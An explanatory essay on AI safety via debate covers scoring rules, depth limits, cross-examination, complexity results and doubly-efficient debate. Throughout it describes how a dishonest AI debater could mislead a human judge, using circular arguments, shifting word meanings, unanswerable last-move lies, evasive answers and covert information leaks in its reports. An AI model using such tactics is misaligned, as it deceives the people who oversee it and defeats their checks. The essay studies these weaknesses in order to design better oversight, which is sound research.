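Shah argued that a player who doesn't object to the other side's argument has more or less accepted that it would survive further debate, which should look bad to the judge even if it doesn't guarantee a loss. Demski thought the dishonest player could explain away the failure to object by saying that the contradiction in the opponent's argument might be deep in the tree or postponed forever. The judge can't rule this out by looking only at the top of the tree.

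Shah's other answer was to explore both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work. Demski agreed that this would be easy to add and said he had only been pointing out that the written rules didn't include it. In the 2 + 2 debate, the argument for 4 would quickly reach claims the judge can check, while the argument for 5 would continue until it hit the depth limit. This difference would give the judge a good reason to choose 4.

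Parallel debate only doubles the work if each line stays inside one player's tree. If every round explored both players' new arguments, the number of lines would double each time, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds. If a player could switch the line to a rival argument halfway down, the dishonest player could escape again. The honest tree also has to fit within the limit, because if neither argument reaches a leaf in time, the judge has no reason to prefer either.

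### Making a false reply cost more than it earns

Demski also tried to remove the reward for having the last word. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge scores each turn as it happens, assuming that nobody will refute it. A player who appears to refute the previous statement gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes gets 0 for that turn. After each turn, the debate has some chance of ending.

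Suppose a player has run out of honest replies but can think of a false one that will convince the judge for the moment. Let p be the chance that the debate ends straight after this reply. If it continues, the opponent will refute the reply. With a penalty of 1 point, the player can expect to gain:

1 − (1 − p) = p

This is more than the 0 points for conceding whenever the debate has any chance of ending, so the player should lie. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected gain is:

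1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p is less than one half, this is negative and the player should concede. The larger penalty makes it too risky to rely on the debate ending before the opponent can answer.

Shah pointed out that the penalty can also silence an honest player. Suppose the first player opens with a lie and the second knows how to refute it. The refutation earns 1 point, but the second player will lose 2 if the first replies with another convincing lie. Refuting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a reply is below one half. Otherwise, the second player concedes and the original lie stands. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", since the chance would have to be below one half in every case.

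He later added a note to the essay saying he no longer thought he had much of an argument for the scoring rule. If a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, a human judge cannot tell an honest pattern of play from a dishonest one. Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because every statement, true or false, would have a convincing answer. If false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word and wins under ordinary scoring.

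Demski still saw some hope in the training process. Even if a convincing lie is always available, such lies might be much harder to find than honest replies, so a model could learn honesty first and stay honest. He admitted that it would be difficult to become confident about this.

### Paying to go deeper

In the market-making discussion, another participant proposed that debaters choose which claims to go deeper into and lose some of their score each time they do. The judge would by default trust only claims that both debaters agreed on, so a debater who wanted the judge to accept a disputed claim would have to give up score to take it down to a leaf.

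Shah first thought this would hurt the honest player, who might have to pay to follow a circular argument far enough to expose it. The proposer explained that the honest player can give a different answer without paying to examine the circular one. The judge then sees two conflicting answers and has no reason to trust the circular debater's claim. If the circular debater pays to support it, the payments add up and the argument never reaches a leaf.

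The proposal didn't include any numbers, but a simple scoring system shows how it could work. Suppose each move to a subclaim subtracts 1 point, the depth limit is 6, and a debater earns 10 points if the judge confirms their claim by checking a leaf. The honest claim is that the list 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2, 8 adds up to 40. It takes three splits to get from this list to a single number.

| Claim | Moves paid for | Reaches a leaf? | Score |
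|---|---:|---|---:|
| 40, with a finite tree | 3 | Yes | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 43, with a circular argument | 6 | No | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| 43, with a circular argument the debater won't pay to explore | 0 | No | 0 |
| 43, with no argument | 0 | No | 0 |

The honest claim beats all the others. The circular claim does no better than an unsupported one, and does worse if defending it carries a penalty. An endless argument scores the same as a circular one. The proposer made the same comparison without numbers, saying that an answer that rests only on an infinite tree loses to one with a finite tree and ties with one that has no support.

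Even a tiny fee would make the circular debater lose to an opponent who said nothing more. But a large fee can also defeat honest debaters. With a prize of 10 points and a fee of 1 per move, an argument that needs ten moves, such as the prime count up to 1,024, earns nothing even if the depth limit allows it. The prize has to be larger than the total fees for the longest honest argument the designers want to encourage.

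If neither side pays, both score 0 and the judge should trust neither claim, since nobody has supported either. *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020) gives a joking example of what can happen if the judge picks a winner anyway. One AI says that a list adds up to 92 and gives no reasons. The other says 91, made up of 50 and 41, and asks the first to point out any mistake. The first AI wins after refusing, on the grounds that giving reasons would only open it to attack and the judge already tends to trust whoever speaks first.

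Treating the debate as a draw prevents a debater from winning with a circular or endless argument, but it gives the models nothing to learn from. The scoring also treats true claims that have no short argument, such as a model's rules of thumb, like bare assertions. The reward rule can stop a circular argument from beating a finite one, but the judge can't use it to determine which of two unsupported claims is true.

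The 2019 rules settled the whole debate on the result of the narrowest dispute and ignored the disagreement above it. In July 2020, Christiano said that the team's newer rules sent the debaters back to the original question after the narrower dispute. A debater who had made an untenable claim about that question would eventually be penalized for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost in the narrower dispute.

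### What the depth limit tells the judge

Christiano gave a rule for how much a judge should believe when a debate stops. If no moves are left, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 moves are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it in a further debate of N moves. An unchallenged claim with ten moves left therefore deserves more trust than the same claim with none left.

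This assumption is false early in training, when a debater may leave a lie alone because it doesn't know how to attack it. Even after training, Christiano thought the judge could conclude only that neither debater expected to win by much if they debated the point further. He called it an open research question how much truth follows from a claim's ability to survive N moves.

Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what judges should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning would benefit from raising any objection that offered a better chance. The honest debater would challenge the objection only if that offered a better chance than conceding. A debater's decision to object or concede can therefore depend on the state of the debate as well as on whether the claim is true. The team thought their instructions to judges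 were probably wrong on this point.

Demski worried that a known depth limit would encourage lies at the end. On the last move, a debater can say something that nobody has time to refute. One move earlier, they can say something that takes more than one move to refute, and so on back through the debate. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round, so that a debater could never be sure that a statement would go unchallenged.

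Random endings also interrupt honest arguments. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average. An argument that has to get past ten possible stopping points finishes only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A smaller chance of stopping would help the honest debater but make some debates very long.

Christiano argued that a judge shouldn't believe a debater's last statement just because nobody can reply. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no moves left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step to X are all obvious. Otherwise, the judge should stay uncertain, and "I don't know but I suspect X" would be a better answer than "definitely X". He thought this made circular arguments unattractive, because uncertainty about the last statement would carry back to the original claim.

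A judge who starts 50% sure of one equation in the 8 − 5 circle should still be 50% sure of it however many times they go round the circle. Christiano's rule works if judges keep track of their uncertainty. But a judge who becomes more confident after each valid step would gain confidence every time they went round.

### Why N moves may not be enough

If every question had a tree at most N moves deep, the judge could draw the much stronger conclusion that no possible argument supports a claim that fails to reach a leaf within N moves. The size of the trees is one reason to share Shah's doubt that every question has such a tree.

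Under the OpenAI rules, an argument contains at most four supporting claims. A debate with a depth limit of N therefore has at most 4ᴺ⁺¹ possible claims in its final round, or 4,194,304 when N = 10. A judge who can look at only one number per claim could not check the sum of a longer list, because the tree would not have a claim for every number. Raising the depth limit by one quadruples this maximum length, but any fixed limit leaves some lists too long to check.

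Designers can set the move limit for a list once they know its length, but when the question is whether a plan is safe, perhaps nobody knows how many moves an honest argument needs. If the limit is too low, the honest debater runs out of moves just as the circular debater does. The judge may not have time to read the debate if the limit is very high.

Christiano pointed out that debaters can choose claims that suit the time available. A good debater with T + 1 moves left will make statements it can defend with T moves left. It might give a rougher estimate, or say that the evidence only favours an answer. The depth limit then affects how precise the honest debater's answer can be, and a longer debate can support a stronger claim. But this requires the judge to prefer a well-supported modest answer to an unsupported confident one.

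### What people have tested

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested recursive debate between language models under rules like these, or measured how often judges notice circular arguments. The closest work tests parts of the process or other kinds of debate.

The OpenAI team tested its rules with people, though Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. People who knew a lot of physics debated in front of judges who knew little, hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team later relied mostly on its own members because it was still finding failures easily. Its 90% accuracy figure was a target for the rules, not a result. In August 2020, Barnes asked for outside volunteers to try to beat the protocol and suggested that OpenAI might later offer prizes for dishonest wins.

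Some later research dropped the explicit tree. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan in which the judge reads the whole argument as one conversation and doesn't have to focus on a single disputed point. If neither side makes a complete, convincing case, the debate can end undecided, so the judge isn't forced to guess at a depth limit. However, the researchers expected that some questions would take a great deal of effort to resolve and that others might be impossible to resolve.

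Their experiments used models based on Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. Two copies argued for different answers to a question about a long passage, and a judge model that couldn't see the passage chose between them. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program checked that the quotes were real. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 questions held back from training. A judge that saw no arguments scored about 67%.

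The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so nobody could point out circular reasoning or ask for a claim to be broken down. Earlier attempts at several rounds of debate had failed partly because the models didn't engage with their opponents' arguments. The researchers also found that the judge did noticeably worse when the debaters differed in skill. A weaker opponent is more likely to miss a circular argument.

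*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) includes a small experiment comparing debate with two other protocols, consultancy and propaganda. It argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to score such protocols and proposes a measure based on the difference between agents' scores. For circular arguments, the relevant comparison is between a debater's scores with a circular argument and with a finite tree. Judges could do well on ordinary questions while debaters using circular arguments still drew often enough to make the strategy worth learning.

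## Can a circle hide in a word whose meaning shifts?

To expose a circular argument, an opponent has to show the judge that a claim has come up twice. This can be hard because a claim can be repeated in different wording, and a sentence can mean something else the second time it is used.

The simplest way to hide a circular argument is to reword a claim. A debater might support 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8, and then support 2 + 5 = 8 by saying that someone who has eight coins and spends five has two left. A program that compared the sentences would find no repetition, but the remark about coins restates 8 − 5 = 2. If the opponent points this out, the debater can insist that the remark is a separate fact about money.

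A definition can also contain the conclusion. Suppose a debater argues that a bridge is safe because every competent engineer recognises it as safe. When the opponent asks who counts as competent, the debater says a competent engineer is one who recognises the bridge as safe. Under that definition, the claim about "every competent engineer" is true even if the bridge is unsafe, because then nobody can recognise it as safe and there are no competent engineers to be exceptions. The claim therefore gives no reason to believe the bridge is safe. A claim graph shows this circle only if it includes the definition of "competent", with an arrow from the definition to what someone must know to apply it.

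A definition can mention its own term without being circular. For example, we can say that 0 is even, 1 is not, and any larger whole number is even if the number 2 below it is even. To check whether 6 is even, we look at 4, then 2, then 0. The definition works because the number gets smaller each time, just as a rank does.

Someone equivocates when they use a word in one sense at one step of an argument and in another sense at the next. Suppose someone argues that Anna is trained, and trained people may operate the crane, so Anna may operate the crane. This argument fails if Anna trained as a nurse. It isn't circular, since neither premise rests on the conclusion, but equivocation can defeat the check for circular arguments. When the opponent points out that the debater has repeated a claim, the debater can reply that a key word meant something else the first time.

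Sometimes that reply is true. A reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues gave the example of an honest debater whose x stands for 2 in one place and 4 in another, where the debater has squared it. So the judge can't assume that a phrase means the same thing each time it appears.

### One reading is true and the other is useful

The OpenAI team kept running into equivocation in its physics debates. Barnes and colleagues describe the pattern as an argument for Y with two parts: X is true, and X implies Y. The dishonest debater words X so that it has two reasonable readings:

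- X1 is true but does not imply Y.
- X2 implies Y but is false.

The debater says they meant X1 if the opponent disputes X, and X2 if the opponent disputes the step from X to Y. Each defence works on its own, but no single reading of X makes the whole argument sound. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and later returns to the bold one.

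One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement here means the volume of water the iceberg pushes aside.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone. The ice does sink lower, so more of it is under water, but this doesn't show that the water spills over, because this reading leaves out the underwater space that the air used to fill. "The iceberg" could also mean the ice and the air together. The water would rise if their total displacement increased, but it doesn't, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and losing some air hardly changes that weight. The debater needed "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when arguing that displacement increased, and the ice and air together when arguing that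 the water would spill.

The honest debater could explain the shift to the judge, but would have to describe how the other debater used the phrase at the top of the argument, how they are using it now, and why the difference matters. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas. They expected less familiar concepts to cause much more trouble.

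A judge can't rule against every debater who speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also say ambiguous things. Decomposition makes the ambiguity worse by separating a small claim from the text that showed what its words meant.

The honest debater could ask which of two readings the other debater meant, but "the displacement due to the iceberg" has many more than two. It may or may not include displaced air. It may mean the volume of ice under the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" may mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller force left after subtracting the air's buoyancy. Ten independent two-way choices like these would give 1,024 readings. If the debate is too short to settle them all, the dishonest debater can keep at least two readings open and choose between them later.

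### Asking a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to list in advance every claim they might need, and then use only those claims. This proved impossible because the tree of possible claims is too large, especially when the opponent is looking for a question the list doesn't cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later.

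Cross-examination does this with a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate. Under the 2019 rules, it works as follows:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system restores a copy of the debater who wrote that text, as the debater was immediately after writing it.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know which part of the argument the questioner plans to attack.
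4. The questioner can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The questioner can then use the question and answer in the debate in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on exchanges that neither side shows. Barnes explained that the rule also defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

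In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask an early copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know whether the later debate needs the answer "only the ice" or "the ice and the air", so it has no safe reply:

| The copy's answer | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Disputes the step to "the water spills over", which needs the total displacement to increase |
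| The ice and the air | Disputes the claim that this whole object sinks lower, since the air escapes |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Shows the judge two contradictory answers |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge the evasion |

The dishonest debater has to settle on a meaning before the debate splits into a branch about X and a branch about whether X implies Y. Without cross-examination, the debater could wait to see which branch the opponent chose before settling on one. Answering at random is unlikely to help, because a copy that flips a coin each time has only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

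Letting the questioner choose the answer also creates a risk for honest debaters. Suppose an honest model words one answer in twenty so badly that it seems to contradict the others. A dishonest opponent who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and could show the judge only that one. The honest debater would then have to provide context by showing what the other copies said.

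### Does "between 5 and 10" include 5?

Barnes and colleagues also use cross-examination in the earlier example of the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater can reach the false count of 5 primes up to 10 by claiming that there are 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10".

The first count is correct, because the primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5. Whether the other count is correct depends on "between". Before writing any objections, the honest debater asks a copy to define the word using the signs for "less than", "greater than" and "equal to". The copy can say that the range includes 5 or that it doesn't:

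| "Between 5 and 10" means | Primes in the range | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 and at most 10 | 7 | There is 1 prime, so the claim of 2 is false |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | There are 2 primes, but 5 is in both ranges, so adding 3 and 2 counts it twice |

In the example, the copy says the range starts above 5. The two ranges then meet without overlapping, so adding their counts is valid. But the count of 2 is false, and the honest debater disputes it. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would instead have disputed the structure of the argument, because the two counts would not add up to the number of primes up to 10.

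The dishonest debater could defend the claim about the wider range by saying that "up to 5" meant "below 5". The ranges would no longer overlap, but there are only 2 primes below 5, so the claim that there are 3 would be false. Every choice of boundaries leaves an error, and cross-examination lets the honest debater locate it before deciding what to dispute.

### Using the same questions to find a circle

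Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, but the same questions can uncover a disguised repeat. An opponent could ask an early copy whether "someone who has eight coins and spends five has two left" asserts anything more than 8 − 5 = 2. If the copy says no, the opponent can show the judge that the argument has returned to its starting point. If it says yes, it has to say what else, and the opponent can dispute that.

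The debater who appealed to competent engineers faces a similar choice. If a copy defines "competent" as recognising that the bridge is safe, the opponent can quote the definition and point out that the premise "every competent engineer approves" would be true even if the bridge were about to collapse. If the copy gives an independent definition, such as holding a licence and having ten years' experience, people can check the premise, and it may be false.

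Combined with ranks, cross-examination could also expose a circle that is too long to fit in the debate. Suppose the rules require ranks to fall from each claim to the claims it rests on, and a dishonest debater argues in a circle of forty claims. The opponent asks copies of that debater from the start of the debate for the rank of each claim. Since ranks can't fall all the way round a circle, the rank must stay the same or rise in at least one step, perhaps from claim 37 to claim 38. The opponent can quote the copies' answers that claim 37 is part of the argument and rests on claim 38, along with the ranks they gave for the two claims. The judge then only has to compare two numbers, without seeing the rest of the circle.

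This deduction from the rules assumes that the copies answer consistently. If a copy gives claim 38 a different rank when asked again, the opponent can show the contradiction. If the debater words one claim in two ways to give it two ranks, the opponent first has to ask whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

### Numbered references to earlier text

The numbers that debaters can attach to text under the OpenAI rules also affect what later claims mean, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". If references can point only to earlier text, they can't form a circle. Number the pieces of text in the order in which the debaters wrote them:

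```
(1) the ice
(2) the volume of (1) below the waterline
(3) (2) increases when the air escapes
```

To find out what (3) means, we look up (2), and then (1), which contains no references. Each reference leads to a lower number, so a text's place in the order acts as a rank that anyone can check.

This no longer works if a debater can change what a number stands for. Suppose a fourth line redefines (1) as "whatever part of the iceberg makes (3) true". We now need (2) to understand (3), (1) to understand (2), and (3) to understand (1). The claim is now that whatever part of the iceberg takes up more volume below the waterline does so. Like the claim about competent engineers, this is true by definition, so the judge learns nothing about the water from it.

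A redefinition can do harm even if it creates no circle. If a debater changes (1) from "the ice" to "the ice and the air", the meanings of (2), (3) and any other claims that use (1) change too, even though their wording stays the same. An opponent who had disputed the step from (3) to "the water spills over" would find that the step was now valid and that they should have disputed (3) instead. To prevent this, every new meaning should get a new number.

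Debaters can still argue in a circle when references only point backwards, because they give the reasons for a claim after making it. The rules let a debater support 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8, then support the second equation by referring back to the first. A line number also guarantees only the wording of the earlier text, so if the first line had said "the iceberg", citing it by number would leave the phrase just as ambiguous.

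Some schemes use pointers to let a person work with text far too long to read. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger allows a message to contain pointers to other text, which can contain pointers of its own. A human can then carry out one step of a huge computation by changing a few symbols and passing on the pointers to everything else. Cross-examination instead lets a debater answer questions about any small part of a huge object that nobody has written out.

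### States too large to write down

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The machine's state includes everything on the tape. Suppose the machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and its state is longer than the whole debate transcript. The dishonest debater gives the starting state A, claims that the halfway state is B, and falsely claims that the final state is C.

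If the debaters could write B out in full, they could keep halving the computation, as in the earlier simulation example, and reach a single wrong step after n rounds.

With such large states, a debater can give only a short, vague description of B. At first, this might not matter much. Barnes and colleagues treat A and C as exact and say that only one halfway state follows from A and only one leads to C. These two states must differ somewhere, so the honest debater can ask about one symbol where they differ and then choose which half to dispute. (Strictly, some machines can reach C from several halfway states, so this step needs extra care.)

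After two moves, all three states in dispute, X, Y and Z, may be vague. An exponential number of readings of Y may be consistent with some reading of X, and an exponential number with some reading of Z, even though no reading of Y is consistent with both. The honest debater faces the iceberg problem again, with far more readings, and can't find out which half is wrong by asking a polynomial number of questions.

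Cross-examination gives every state an exact meaning. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate, "What is symbol i of the state at time k?" The copy's most common answer for each i and k fixes one symbol, and together these symbols define a complete state S_k. Nobody writes S_k down, but the honest debater can play as if the dishonest debater had committed to all these states at the start.

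The honest debater then keeps choosing a half that contains an error until only one step is left, from S_j to S_{j+1}. A single step of the machine involves only a few symbols, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater sticks to S_j and S_{j+1}, the judge sees an invalid step. If the dishonest debater changes a symbol to make the step look valid, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater from the start for that symbol. The copy gives the original answer more than half the time, so a few repetitions are very likely to produce a contradiction that the judge can see.

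### From PSPACE to NEXP

A computer can find optimal play in an ordinary debate by searching the possible transcripts one at a time, using about as much memory as one transcript. If the transcript has polynomial length, the problem is in PSPACE, so ordinary debate cannot go beyond that class. With cross-examination, the copies' answers act as an exponentially long document in which the debaters can look up individual symbols.

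This is how debate with cross-examination can settle problems in NEXP, the class where a "yes" answer has written evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. A debater who argues for "yes" commits, through its copies, to the evidence and to a record of the computation that checks it. If the right answer is "no", the check must fail for any evidence, so the record contains an error. The opponent finds the error, and the judge looks only at that place. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger.

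*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up to Hubinger's post, also classifies debate with cross-examination under NEXP. By Hubinger's definition, a method reaches a complexity class if a human who can solve polynomial-time problems has a judging strategy that makes every optimal model answer every problem in that class correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to verify those answers.

A commenter on Hubinger's post thought this left a large gap. If real machines can solve only polynomial-time problems, nobody can build the optimal debaters in these proofs, so the proofs don't show that trained debaters would be safe. Another commenter replied that trained models are never literally optimal, but it still helps to know what would happen if they were. For example, people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

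Barnes similarly conceded to Filan that the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which she called totally unreasonable for real models. A model may have clever ways to solve some problems that look impossibly large to people, but it can't solve every problem in NEXP. If the honest debater can't find the wrong step in the dishonest debater's argument, it won't know which step to question in cross-examination.

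### What the copies must know and must not know

The argument also assumes that the copy under questioning knows nothing about what happened after the point at which it was copied. If its answers depend on the later debate, it can choose whichever meaning is convenient, just like the original debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define cross-examination as questioning independent copies that cannot communicate. With a language model, they suggest removing the earlier messages of the debate from the text that the model receives. That hides the debate from the copy, but the copy could still infer from the wording of the question why the questioner is asking.

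Each debater must also know how copies of the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues say each does, because the debaters are copies of each other and know all the same things. They also assume that, if the answers vary, the honest debater knows how likely each one is. Without this knowledge, the honest debater couldn't tell which half of the computation contains the error, because asking for every symbol of every state would take far too long.

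Two copies of a model don't automatically have the same information during a debate. One may have used almost all its computation on its own argument and little on the other's. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the internal calculations a model makes as it processes text. One debater could then draw on the other's calculations as well as their shared training. Two separate conversations with the same language model wouldn't satisfy this assumption.

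Some later work uses the term more narrowly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater carries out a computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. This is meant to save the judge effort, whereas the OpenAI team mainly wanted to stop debaters from changing what their words meant.

### What the team tried with people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the OpenAI team looked for rules that would have a similar effect. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round the question was about. The other debater confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without going back again, each could predict every answer that mattered to them. But a debater who expects to lose could keep going back so that the debate never finishes, so this version relies on good faith.

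Another version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their teammates debate and write notes about what they mean. If Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob's teammate then reads the debate and notes only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's teammate, who has read the whole debate so far, sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Bob's teammate. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

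The team had not tested this version, and readers soon found a way to exploit it. Because a blind guess is right half the time, if Alice has only a 10% chance of winning the debate, she can raise it to 50% by challenging an honest answer. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions and having Alice's team win if Bob and his teammate disagree. But then Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well answer differently, while a dishonest pair could agree beforehand to always say yes.

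Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they didn't compare how often judges were right with and without it. Their human debates are good evidence that ambiguity is a real problem, since it came up repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that cross-examination solves it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that judges in its own human debates may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed strong strategies or gave up too easily, and that warning applies here too.

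### The evasive debater

Barnes and colleagues most feared a strategy that combines evasion with inconsistency. When the opponent asks whether claim C is true, a copy of the debater might say that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. This answer is hard to contradict later because it commits the debater to nothing.

They answer that the debater shouldn't then be able to use C, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier refusal. A debater who avoids every specific claim will have nothing to argue with. But some questions are badly framed, and an honest debater should say so, so the judge can't penalise every refusal. A dishonest debater might refuse just often enough to keep two readings open. Barnes and colleagues thought this kind of strategy might defeat cross-examination, and that the questioning might also create new ways to delay or confuse a debate.

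Barnes and colleagues also worried about training, because a debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies have to agree with one another. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they make different moves. If teammates always choose rock, the other team can predict it and choose paper. If each player chooses at random, teammates match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case the debaters' behaviour might keep changing during training and never settle on honesty.

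Even if cross-examination fixes the meaning of every claim, a debater can still choose which true claims to make and how to frame them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, where a debater reports a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly, depending on the answer to an unrelated hidden question, and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist across several rounds limits this but does not prevent it.

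Some more recent protocols leave out cross-examination. In prover-estimator debate, one model breaks claims into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debaters no longer offer counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute's list of open problems includes bringing back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without losing the protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find.

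## How does doubly-efficient debate fix the order of claims in advance?

Under the rules so far, each debater decides how to break down its own claims, so a dishonest debater can make a circular argument. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having everyone accept, before the debate starts, a step-by-step procedure for answering the question. The debaters then argue only about whether one of them followed it correctly.

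Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to limit how much computation an honest debater needs, not to rule out circular arguments. The PSPACE result for the original form of debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might need it. If the best move depends on 100 yes-or-no choices still to come, finding it by brute force means considering 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. No real model could do this, while a dishonest opponent might need much less computation.

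Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted the honest debater to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the judge to need very few human judgements. Their example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, but experts can't read a whole contract every time the model needs feedback. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

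### One transcript and one challenge

The agreed procedure, M, can be a program or a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps are calculations, and others are oracle queries, which send a yes-or-no question to a black box, O, and get back an answer. The black box usually represents human judgement, but it can also represent a web search or a sensor.

Suppose M takes T steps to answer a question x. The results of these steps, y₁ to y_T, form a transcript, and y_T is the final answer. Each step t may read the results of a set of earlier steps, I(t).

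Debater A argues that the answer is yes, and debater B argues that it is no. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the debate has three moves:

1. A writes out a complete transcript, a₁ to a_T.
2. B names one step t that A supposedly got wrong, along with the earlier steps in I(t).
3. The judge reads a_t and the earlier results it depends on, and checks that one step. If the step is an oracle query, the judge asks a person. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it is not.

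While preparing their moves, the debaters predict how people would answer each oracle query. Only the judge asks real people, so a procedure that calls for a million human judgements requires at most one from a real person.

### A contract with one false step

Suppose a company will sign a contract only if people find at least three of its four clauses clear. The procedure has eight steps, and A falsely claims that the contract passes. (The formal model records one yes or no per step, but small numbers make the example easier to follow.)

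| Step | Instruction | Correct result | A's transcript |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Ask whether clause 1 is clear (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ask whether clause 2 is clear | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Ask whether clause 3 is clear | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Ask whether clause 4 is clear | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Add the results of steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Add the results of steps 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Add the results of steps 5 and 6 | 2 | 3 |
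| 8 | Write 1 if step 7 gave at least 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four of A's results are wrong, but A failed to follow the procedure only at step 3. Step 6 should have given 1, but A's result of 2 follows from A's own results for steps 3 and 4. If B challenged step 6, the judge would add 1 and 1, get 2, and declare A the winner.

B runs the procedure and finds that its results first differ from A's at step 3. The judge shows clause 3 to a person, who says it is unclear, and B wins. The judge has asked one question and read one line of the transcript.

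### Why the steps cannot support each other

Any transcript that ends in a wrong answer has a first wrong result. Each step reads only earlier results, so the first wrong result, like the minimal false claim in the earlier proof, depends on nothing false. A must have broken the procedure at that step, and the judge can see this by checking the step.

Each result can depend only on results with lower step numbers, so the step number is a rank. A can't use the contract's passing to argue that clause 3 is clear, because step 3 takes only the clause as input and the contract doesn't pass or fail until step 8.

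Ranking claims by their place in the procedure also works for claims with no natural measure of size. "The contract passes" comes later in the procedure than "clause 3 is clear", though it is not obviously bigger. Debaters don't declare the ranks, so a dishonest debater cannot choose convenient ones. Each leaf is a single step. The judge takes its inputs as given and checks the step by calculation or by asking a person.

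### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol with three quantities: the honest debater's time, the judge's time and the number of oracle queries the judge makes. They also define two probabilities, c and s, with c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, an honest A convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever B does.
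- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, a dishonest A convinces the judge with probability at most s, provided B is honest.

When human answers never vary, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins. The honest debaters and the judge have time limits, but the dishonest debater does not.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, judge reads every message | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
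| Fixed human answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying human answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

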